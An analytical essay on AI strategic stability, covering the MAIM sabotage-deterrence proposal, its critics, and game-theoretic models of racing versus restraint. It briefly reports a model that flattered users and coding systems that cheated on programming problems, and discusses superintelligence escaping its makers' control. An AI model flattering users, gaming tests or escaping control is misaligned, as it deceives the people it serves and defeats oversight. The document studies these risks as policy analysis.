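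The inspection protocol faced other obstacles besides commercial secrecy. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running secret defensive projects, including a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, that would have been awkward to explain to inspectors. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biotechnology, which Western governments refused. European allies thought that even imperfect inspections would deter some cheating, but the talks ran by consensus, so American opposition was enough to block the protocol, and the convention still has no inspectors.

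Chemical companies, by contrast, supported their own treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sends international inspectors into private factories, and the industry helped design procedures that let a plant cover sensitive equipment during a visit. Negotiators can therefore sometimes solve the problem of trade secrets, at least when companies want the treaty.

AI looks more like the biological case. An AI company's most valuable asset is its models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and they are as easy to copy as a microbe. Companies also guard their training methods closely. An inspector checking whether a company was training a forbidden model might have to look at both.

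## Mutual assured AI malfunction and other ideas of AI stability

The missile agreements of 1972 limited launchers and radars that satellites could count. AI is much harder to count. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that existing tests of AI's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. In a crisis, two governments might each believe that AI had given them the advantage, and both might choose to fight.

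Specialists who write about AI and stability worry about two dangers. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, deals with one of them, the use of AI by armed forces. Autonomous weapons might escalate a crisis faster than people could stop it, or planners might follow brittle advice from software they cannot inspect. Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches would reduce this danger whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

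The other danger comes from the race to build more capable AI, because a power might attack a rival that seemed about to win. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls for a global security architecture that keeps "enough stability among competing actors". Its co-authors include Boudreaux, who had earlier argued that powers need a shared understanding of AI stability. Strategists disagree about what would be enough, and much of their debate since 2025 has been about one proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction.

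### How MAIM would work

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They proposed that rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, and called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered the main critics six months later. In their version, the argument has six steps:

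1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. Rivals could not trust its promise to use this power peacefully. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
3. The most plausible route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design their own successors.
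4. Projects of this kind are vulnerable. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.
5. Rivals will therefore threaten to sabotage such a project, and will do so if they think it is about to succeed.
6. A government that expects this response will not make an open bid for dominance.

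Hendrycks and Khoja think states will have these fears and make these threats whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. They want governments to make the threats more predictable by saying which activities they might sabotage, setting out a ladder of responses that starts with mild ones, and continuing to talk to each other about where the limits are. Governments would also avoid protecting their own AI projects so heavily that rivals became alarmed. Later, they could add verification, such as tracking the location of chips or using AI to help inspect data centres.

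Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence could then lead to a treaty. A wary government would not accept a voluntary halt unless it could detect and stop violations, and fear of sabotage would give both sides a reason to build the necessary monitoring. If this is right, powers could begin to hold back without first sharing an idea of AI stability. Each would only have to fear what the other might do, and the shared understanding could come later, as much of it did in the missile talks.

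Simulation exercises offer some evidence that governments might turn to sabotage. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies. Teams whose governments are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. RAND ran exercises on how the American government should respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. But players don't face the real consequences of their choices, so actual leaders might be more cautious.

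RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race mathematically. In its simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma played once, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but both end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, whereas Jervis expected repetition to help. The model supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that rivals will be tempted to use sabotage, but not their hope that under MAIM the threat alone will be enough, since both sides in the model carry out the sabotage.

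### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a RAND critique, appeared in the same month as the proposal. As quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, it argued that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI development as by having rivals sabotage it, since it loses the programme either way. On this argument, a government might as well race and hope to succeed.

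This objection is stronger the more a government has to give up. Suppose a government values AI dominance at 100, ordinary AI development at 20 and having no AI programme at 0. It expects sabotage to stop nine out of ten bids for dominance and to destroy its whole programme each time. A bid is then worth 10 on average. If its rivals demand that it stop developing AI altogether, it does better to race, because complying is worth 0. If they demand only that it avoid fully automated AI research, it does better to comply, because it keeps ordinary development, worth 20.

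Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar reply. They would limit the threat to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that a rival could choose safer ones. They add that even a government determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. But a narrow demand is harder to monitor than a broad one. Satellite images might show that a country has switched off its largest data centres, but not whether the computers in a working data centre are running a chatbot or designing the next AI system.

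In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr also doubts that either power could carry out the threat. He writes that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have much smaller actions in mind, such as delaying the one project that seems about to succeed. That is more credible, but a government can restart a project or move it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) partly favour MAIM but expect it only to slow AI down. Hendrycks and Khoja want little more than that, since they hope to postpone a dangerous race for some years while governments build something more stable.

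The threat of sabotage would also restrain the two powers to different degrees. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, observes that a losing state might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy a better one. Fear of retaliation would not restrain it much. The leader would have stronger reason to be careful because it has more to lose. Supporters of MAIM may want this, but an American government that believes it is ahead would have less reason than China to accept the arrangement.

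### Knowing when to act

In nuclear deterrence, a government knows when to retaliate because it cannot miss a nuclear attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford counts this clear red line among the reasons nuclear deterrence works. *Refining MAIM* is a paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of the dangers of superintelligence. It compares MAIM with the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it. The paper finds that MAIM in its current form falls short of these conditions.

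Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they do have a red line, the start of fully automated AI research, and that a red line doesn't have to be precise. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently", and so far nobody has brought down the country's power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with vague red lines and clarify them through continuing talks.

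In the power grid comparison, everyone would notice a national blackout, so the only doubt is how the Americans would respond. With AI research, rivals would not know whether anyone had crossed the line, and they might not agree on where it was. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from research in which AI only assists, but a company could move gradually from one to the other, with fewer people checking more work each month. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building new AI.

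Time is another difficulty. In MIRI's analysis, David Abecassis argues that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections expect the process to take months to years. If waiting for a recursion proves too late, they propose that governments agree on earlier red lines, which monitoring would help to enforce. Earlier lines would leave more time but also cover more ordinary research.

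Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains how observers could raise false alarms or miss real advances. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. They might also miss a better algorithm that needed few chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than comparable American ones. A rival of the United States would also have to watch at least a dozen American companies working on advanced AI, many of them at several sites.

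Even good monitoring would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that a rival makes a bid in 2 per cent of years, that monitoring detects 90 per cent of bids, and that it raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. In 1,000 such years:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years with a real bid | 18 | 2 |
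| 980 years without one | 49 | 931 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are real, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about 73 per cent of the time, even though its monitoring catches nine bids in ten. If two powers monitored each other this well for ten years and neither made a bid, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming that their errors were independent.

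Analysts could reduce false alarms by waiting for a second source. If two independent sources were each as good as the one in the example, and the government acted only when both indicated a bid, about 87 per cent of its alarms would be real, though it would miss 19 per cent of bids instead of 10 per cent. The reduction in false alarms is a good argument for adding inspections to espionage. But sources are rarely independent, since a rival that hides its progress would try to deceive all of them, and a second source takes time to consult. Arnold points out that a government would be afraid to wait if it thought missing a real bid would leave it permanently under its rival's control.

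Spying could itself make relations worse. Arnold notes that an agent inside a rival's laboratory to measure its progress can also steal its methods and speed up his own country's programme. The rival cannot easily tell which he came to do.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but say that it applies to any race towards superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They have a point, because the 49 false alarms in the example would occur under any policy. MAIM could, however, change how governments respond to them. If responses escalate in steps, a false alarm might lead first to a demand for an explanation and do little harm. But a government making a real bid would gain time while it explained.

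### Striking first and striking back

Mazarr's deepest objection is to the comparison with mutual assured destruction, which relied on each side's ability to retaliate. He argues that MAIM reverses this logic by making a first strike the normal response to a rival's progress. He and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studied the other's programme with near-paranoid intensity.

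Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM depends on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and they compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that nuclear deterrence has worked even though the real world never fully met its assumptions, and that critics should not judge MAIM by its standards. They also see sabotage as self-defence and a bid for total dominance as the real aggression.

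MAIM might be less prone to surprise attack than Mazarr's comparison suggests, at least early in a race. Unlike a bomber on an open airfield, a data centre is a target but not a means of retaliation. If China sabotaged an American AI project, the United States would still have the agents and missiles it needed to sabotage a Chinese one, so China would gain little by striking first. This protection would weaken as one side neared superintelligence, because, as Mazarr warns, whoever got there before being hit could then stop the other from attacking. Each side would therefore have the strongest reason to strike when it was hardest to know what the other had achieved.

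The Iranian comparison also has limited use, because the United States could act against Iran without fearing Iranian nuclear retaliation. China, Russia and the United States all have nuclear weapons, and any of them might treat an attack on its leading companies as the start of a war.

### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr proposes an alternative that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

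- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They could also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.
- Each would collect as much intelligence as possible on the other's progress, and on signs of misuse or loss of control.
- Each would keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
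- Each would make itself harder to hurt, by dispersing and defending its AI facilities and by preparing its infrastructure and population for disruption.

The last element is the most important. Mazarr wants it to do what secure nuclear forces did in the Cold War. A country that could keep functioning after an AI-enabled attack and still retaliate would have less reason to panic about a rival's progress.

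The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small advances, at different times in different fields, so no single step would give one country control of the rest. Mazarr expects even very intelligent AI to struggle with biology and strategic decision-making, because so many causes interact in them. Discoveries would also need testing, and somebody would have to build new factories. He worries more about a series of smaller disasters, caused by terrorists, criminals or malfunctioning AI, that neither power could prevent by attacking the other.

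AI progress in 2026 fits the expectation of uneven progress better than the expectation of gradual progress. AI improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where Miles Brundage, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, had expected it to surpass people first. It is still weaker at open-ended work. But AI research depends on programming more than on any other skill. Rendall and colleagues think that coding agents may already be an early stage of the self-reinforcing improvement that Mazarr considers unlikely to come suddenly. AI could therefore remain poor at biology or diplomacy and still cause an abrupt jump in AI research. Mazarr's point about testing and factories is stronger, because the need for them would slow the effects of a breakthrough even if it came overnight.

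Resilient Equilibrium limits attacks but not AI. If both powers invest to avoid falling behind, each may see the other's investment as an attempt to get ahead, recreating the security dilemma. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would achieve little because the two governments do not trust each other enough. He also concedes that leaders who believed in a sudden threshold might act violently, whether or not it existed.

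Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, try not to rely on a forecast of how fast AI will progress. Their strategy for the United States aims to prevent a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible for afterwards, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down. Like Mazarr, they would make the country's AI industry more resilient. They would also prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as quickly as rivals develop them. They took the idea from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

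AGI Rideout would be useful if rivals misjudged each other or if progress came in bursts. It would be much less useful against a superintelligence that escaped its makers, since a country could hardly withstand an opponent that is better than all its experts at finding weak points. Because AGI Rideout does not restrict progress, other policies would have to address that danger.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

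The case for MAIM starts from the fear that the first country with superintelligence could overpower all others. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the volume with Kreps and Mueller that such a country could not overpower a state with well-protected nuclear weapons. To escape mutual vulnerability, it would need either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's weapons or a defence that stopped nearly all of them.

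A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent planner could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the attack harder by using decoys and disconnecting its nuclear command systems from outside networks. If a rival built an excellent missile shield, the defender could find other ways to deliver a bomb.

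Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own. Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country that cares intensely about the outcome can outbid a much richer one.

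If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could come second in the race for superintelligence and still be safe from conquest. This would limit how much it could lose by being exploited, which Jervis thinks matters most. A country that is behind in AI could also stop safely, which Horowitz and Kahn's account of AI's gradual value seems to rule out. Collective restraint would therefore be less risky, but two countries with nothing to fear from each other's AI may also see less need for it.

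He largely admits the limits of his argument. He has no military answer to an AI that could control the minds of leaders or whole populations, although he thinks this fanciful. Countries that thought their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable might rush to build more, which would create its own dangers. He takes no position on AI that acts against people by itself. He worries more that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons and help propagandists destroy public trust. The United States and China might find a common interest in preventing AI-assisted bioterrorism, like the one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

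Fearon's reassurance would do little good if leaders did not believe it. Mueller, who gives beliefs more weight than facts, groups the ways to prevent an attack under three headings:

- A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack seems likely to fail. It has to pay for the defences in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever it has left undefended.
- It can threaten to retaliate. This should discourage a large and obvious attack, but not an attacker who hopes that nobody will identify him.
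- It can reassure its rival, for example with more transparency or an agreement to share technology, so that leaving the project alone looks better than attacking it.

Mueller's emphasis on beliefs gives the RAND claim some of its best support. If leaders in Washington and Beijing both came to believe that the loser of an AI race would survive, each would have less reason to attack, even if nothing else changed. His account also suggests how a shared idea could do harm. If both governments believed the winner would take everything, they would be more likely to fight, even though they understood each other.

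### Speed, secrecy and the long wait

Kreps most fears the uncertain years before AGI. She compares them to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other's intentions, which helped cause repeated crises between them. The faster race she favors would also have to be more visible. Companies could publish test results, and governments could track their rivals' use of computing power and electricity.

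AGI might then also calm relations by giving rivals partly similar forecasts. Kreps imagines governments and companies running separate simulation systems with common rules for inputs and outputs. She does not expect the powers to trust a single machine under United Nations control. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could use its own system to forecast how its rival would interpret the move. Kreps admits that similar errors across the systems would be dangerous, especially if leaders treated the forecasts as neutral truth.

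Kreps's argument seems to depend mostly on transparency and rather little on speed. She acknowledges that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that does not. A faster race would encourage the corner-cutting that Brundage fears, and it would surely also give governments more reason to keep secrets. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, a range that looks too long given the progress since then. The ambiguous period may therefore be shorter than she feared, but rivals have not become open enough to make it safe.

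Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work on the "dead zone" explains why AI is so hard to inspect, suggest that a "cartel" of leading states and companies could make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI without opening every laboratory to inspectors. The cartel might require verifiable watermarks or separate hardware, and companies would join to keep access to government contracts and rich markets. This might help an observer identify an AI-guided weapon, but it would help less with a general-purpose model, which could assist both civilian researchers and weapons designers.

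### Conflicting signals

These ideas disagree about what is dangerous and about which kinds of restraint would help:

| Idea | Main danger | What the powers should refrain from |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | One power gains a monopoly of superintelligence or loses control of it | Fully automated AI research, and heavy protection of AI projects |
| Resilient Equilibrium | A series of AI-enabled disasters, and wars that start from fear | Attacks on each other's AI programmes |
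| AGI Rideout | Conflict driven by the belief that the first to AGI wins for good | Relying on victory in the race for safety; no limit on progress |
| Fearon's view | Terrorism and subversion with the help of AI, and panic about coming second | Arms races and pre-emptive attacks over imagined wonder weapons |
| Kreps's view | A long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do | Secrecy about progress |
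| Mueller's view | Leaders who believe, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is about to win | Preventive attacks |

Only MAIM would restrict how countries develop AI. The other ideas of stability would mostly restrict attacks, secrecy or overreaction, so two governments could adopt any of them and keep building more powerful systems. A shared idea of AI stability might therefore not be enough for anyone who wants a treaty against superintelligence.

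Some of the advice is also contradictory. Suppose that China spreads out its data centres and defends them heavily. An American official who follows Mazarr should be pleased, since a secure China has less reason to attack, but one who follows Hendrycks and Khoja should be alarmed. They write that if a rival hardens its projects and dismisses demands for transparency, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks. A measure one government took to calm a crisis could therefore bring the other closer to war, and in this respect the RAND claim is persuasive.

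The evidence that Chinese strategists recognise any of these ideas is thin and mostly second-hand. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition rather than a moment of decisive defeat. In their view, putting AI to use will matter as much as having the best model, and freely available Chinese models will win influence abroad. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

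Mueller suggests why Beijing might not want to attack even if the United States were about to reach AGI. China could let the Americans take the lead, then steal or copy the results and try to use them better. Its leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. On this view, China would spy heavily on American laboratories, but sabotage would be a mistake because it would destroy the work China wanted to copy. Americans who expected MAIM to work might mistake this spying for preparation for an attack.

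In the 1960s, Soviet specialists published rebuttals of the American case against missile defences, but comparable Chinese replies to MAIM or competing ideas of AI stability are hard to find. Until such replies appear, if the American government leaves its data centres exposed as a gesture of restraint, it cannot assume that anyone in Beijing will see it that way.

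## The argument that racing to superintelligence defeats its purpose

Most strategists who write about AI stability explain how rivals could survive an AI race. To give up racing, each rival would also have to believe it would do better if everyone held back. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, instead recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They accept the assumptions that lead people to favour racing, but argue that the same assumptions imply racing is extremely dangerous.

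### Three barriers to winning

The case for racing starts from the belief that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

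Katzke and Futerman think the first country would gain such an advantage only under two conditions. The jump in ability would have to be sudden, because rivals could match gradual progress or interfere with it. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. They also assume that governments understand all this and care above all about survival. A government that did not understand it would have no reason to race.

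If all of this is true, an American superintelligence project would give China the motive for sabotage that MAIM relies on. China might attack while it still could, in the hope of keeping any war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to race either.
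- The United States might hide how close it was. Its use of electricity, its construction sites and the movements of its researchers would probably give it away.
- China might hold off because it expected to win. The race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

Espionage makes the problem worse. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the United States loses the lead it funded, but if they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

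A country that avoided war would still have to control what it built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely the country is to fail, but they argue that if the assumptions behind the case for racing are right, failure is both more dangerous and more likely. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be a mortal danger to its makers if it escaped. A sudden jump in ability would also leave them little time to check whether the methods that controlled the previous system still worked on the new one.

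Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the political system it was meant to defend. The few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country too, including its courts, legislature and army. The system might carry out illegal orders that soldiers could refuse. A race makes this danger worse because the government would have to develop the system quickly and in secret.

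These three barriers are a serious problem for anyone who expects the winner to dominate completely, but they matter less if the winner's advantage would be smaller. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, China has less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, although the two are hard to separate when coding agents already help to build their successors.

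The third barrier also applies unequally to the two main rivals. Katzke and Futerman describe it as a threat to liberal democracy, which China's leaders are not trying to preserve. Those leaders might still fear a general or a chief executive who controlled a superintelligence, but they would have less to lose from concentrated power itself. The case for Chinese restraint therefore depends mostly on the dangers of war and loss of control.

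### Why competitors cut corners

Miles Brundage's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues gives evidence that competition already weakens safety. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had published policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if their rivals did. Outside experts typically had a few days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

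Brundage accepts that companies test faster partly because they have become better at it. But if that were the whole explanation, he argues, they would be fixing more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered its users, and users reported that coding systems, including Anthropic's, cheated on programming problems.

These are commercial failures, and governments might be more careful with a system they regarded as a weapon. They might also be less careful, because they would fear defeat, whereas a company fears losing customers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence about how competition affects people's choices. Participants in a simplified race could choose safe or unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those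 who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game cannot predict what a cabinet would do, but the result suggests that better information about the danger might not be enough to stop a government that thinks it is losing.

Brundage believes countries also have a larger interest in escaping this competition together, though they do not see it clearly. Whether they act on that interest depends on how dangerous they think the race is and what they expect their rivals to do.

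### How dangerous a race has to be

An example with invented numbers can show how these two beliefs interact. Two powers each choose whether to hold back or race to superintelligence. If no catastrophe happens, each gets a payoff of 4 when both hold back and 2 when both race; when only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

A catastrophe, such as a war or an AI that nobody can control, costs each side 20, whoever caused it. Its probability is *r* if one side races and 1.5*r* if both do. Subtracting the expected cost gives one side's payoffs:

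| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 − 20*r* |
| **Race** | 5 − 20*r* | 2 − 30*r* |

Suppose first that the other side holds back. Racing is better if 5 − 20*r* is more than 4, which means that *r* is below 5 per cent. Now suppose that the other side races. Racing is better if 2 − 30*r* is more than −20*r*, which means that *r* is below 20 per cent. The danger therefore decides which game the two powers are playing:

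- Below 5 per cent, racing is best whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would still be better off if both held back.
- Between 5 and 20 per cent, each side does best by doing what the other does. This is a stag hunt.
- Above 20 per cent, holding back is best even if the other side races, because a second racer would add more danger than it could gain.

In this example, both sides still race when the chance of catastrophe is 4 per cent, which is far from negligible. This contradicts Katzke and Futerman's claim that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma) as long as the chance of disaster is more than negligible.

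In a stag hunt, each side also has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. At *r* = 10 per cent, a side that holds back gets 4 if the other does too and −2 if it does not. A side that races gets 3 or −1. If *q* is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is at least as good as racing when:

4*q* − 2(1 − *q*) ≥ 3*q* − (1 − *q*)

This simplifies to *q* ≥ 50 per cent. Each side will accept more doubt about the other when the danger is greater. It needs to be only 20 per cent confident at *r* = 15 per cent, but about 88 per cent confident at *r* = 6 per cent.

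Katzke and Futerman use this relationship to argue that inspections would not have to be perfect. In their example, both sides get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they race, and a side that races alone gets 2 while the other gets 0. (Their table lists the last two payoffs in an unusual order, but their description of the game makes the meaning clear.) With those numbers, a government would hold back if it thought there was more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival would too. The principle is sound, but the low figure depends on their assumption that a country would gain little by racing alone.

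### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Suppose the first side believes *r* is 2 per cent and the second believes it is 10 per cent. The first expects 4.6 from racing alone and 4 from joint restraint. If the second races, the first expects 1.4 from racing too and −0.4 from holding back. So the first side races whatever the second does.

The second side would hold back if the first did. But if it knows the first side's estimate, it also knows the first will race. It then expects −2 from holding back and −1 from racing, so it races too. Both sides think joint restraint would be better than the race they end up in, which the first values at 1.4 and the second at −1.

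The first side faces a prisoner's dilemma, so neither goodwill from the second side nor inspections would make a difference. Negotiators would have to change the first side's payoffs or its beliefs about the danger.

Each side also needs to know what the other believes. Suppose that both put *r* at 10 per cent, but each thinks the other probably puts it at 2 per cent. Each then expects the other to race, so both race even though their estimates are the same. This is a good argument for the RAND claim that powers need a shared understanding before they can agree. But the shared estimate also has to be high enough, because two governments that both put *r* at 2 per cent would race even if each knew the other's estimate.

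Three RAND researchers reach a similar conclusion with fewer numerical assumptions in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In their formal model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses either a steady pace or a faster, riskier one. The winner benefits more than the loser, but if either country chooses the faster pace, both bear the expected harm of a catastrophe.

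Suppose the winner receives 10 and the loser 2. If both countries go at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, while a country that speeds up alone has an 80 per cent chance. Speeding up therefore adds 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to a country's expected gain. If the expected loss from a catastrophe is below 2.4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2.4, they are in a stag hunt, and an agreement to go slowly can last. However great the danger, a country in this model will not hold back while the other races, because a second racer adds nothing to the risk.

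Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge it the same way, and they leave differing perceptions to later research. They say that cooperation also needs ways to share information and check commitments. They mention nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as precedents, saying that in both cases recognising a danger led rivals to hold back together. The convention is an unfortunate choice, since the Soviet Union was expanding its germ-weapons programme when it signed.

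### What happens as the race goes on

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in which AGI might arrive in any round, and countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until it does. If the chance of arrival in each round rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the final prize and the final danger matter nine times as much relative to those earnings. As AGI gets closer, this makes restraint harder in a prisoner's dilemma but easier in a stag hunt, because the danger gets closer too. Two governments that disagree about the danger could therefore draw opposite conclusions about restraint from the same breakthrough.

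In Philip Root's 2026 model for RAND, both powers end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make competition worse. Of the factors he adds, only dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, AI with the wrong goals, and the spread of dangerous systems, could create conditions for cooperation, particularly on non-proliferation.

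Root differs from Abraham and colleagues on how much repetition helps. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, each country can threaten to speed up permanently if the other cheats. That threat can keep both at a steady pace if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and they earn more in the meantime than they would if both sped up. But in both studies a shared danger is what can make restraint attractive, and a government cannot learn from any model how large that danger is.

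*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to deploy a risky technology and shows that safety research can sometimes make a disaster more likely. Each state learns more about the technology over time. It can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. For both states, a disaster is worse than losing the race.

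They call the cost of losing to the other side "enmity". In one example with low enmity, they vary the chance that each use of the most powerful version causes a disaster:

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do in the safest stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both always use the most powerful version they can |
| About 17–20% | The state that is behind waits |
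| Above about 20% | The leader waits too, and if the other catches up, both use a weaker version |

If engineers cut the technology's risk of disaster from 21 to 16 per cent, each use becomes safer, but the two states become much more willing to use it, so the overall chance of disaster can rise. Once the technology is safe enough that both states would use it anyway, further improvements reduce the total risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they were already willing to take the risk.

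The same thing happens in the earlier two-power example. At *r* = 10 per cent, two powers that trust each other hold back, and there is no risk from racing. If safety research reduces *r* to 4 per cent, both race, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 6 per cent, and each side's expected payoff falls from 4 to 0.8. This is a reason to agree on limits before partial safety gains make racing look acceptable. It is not a reason to stop safety research, since reducing *r* to 1 per cent would cut the chance of a catastrophe to 1.5 per cent.

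Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is high, a capable state that is slightly behind has the strongest motive to cut corners, because it can still win but only by taking risks. The people who fell behind in the 2026 experiment behaved similarly. This weakens a common argument for racing, that a large American lead would give time for safety work. The lead might give the United States that time but also make China more reckless.

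### What restraint would cost

The strongest objections to restraint concern the benefits it gives up and the beliefs of the leading country. The payoff of 4 for joint restraint already includes some loss, because both sides give up the possible benefits of safe superintelligence. If that loss were larger and the payoff were only 3, racing would be the best choice up to *r* = 10 per cent instead of 5.

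Economic growth is one part of the loss. RAND researchers estimate that an economy using AI agents, which can act on their own, would grow an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster between 2025 and 2045 than one that limits AI to tools. They assume that AI safety problems have been solved, so their estimate includes the benefits of autonomy but not the danger. A treaty that banned superintelligence but allowed many less capable agents would give up only part of this growth.

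Delaying superintelligence could also lead to deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would prevent 10 million deaths a year by speeding up medical research. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a one-year delay would prevent more deaths among them than it caused only if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 800. A thirty-year delay would have to reduce it by almost 4 percentage points. People who put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more could accept such a delay if the time were well spent, but those who put it at 1 per cent could not. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, but a delay that did not reduce the risk would still save nobody.

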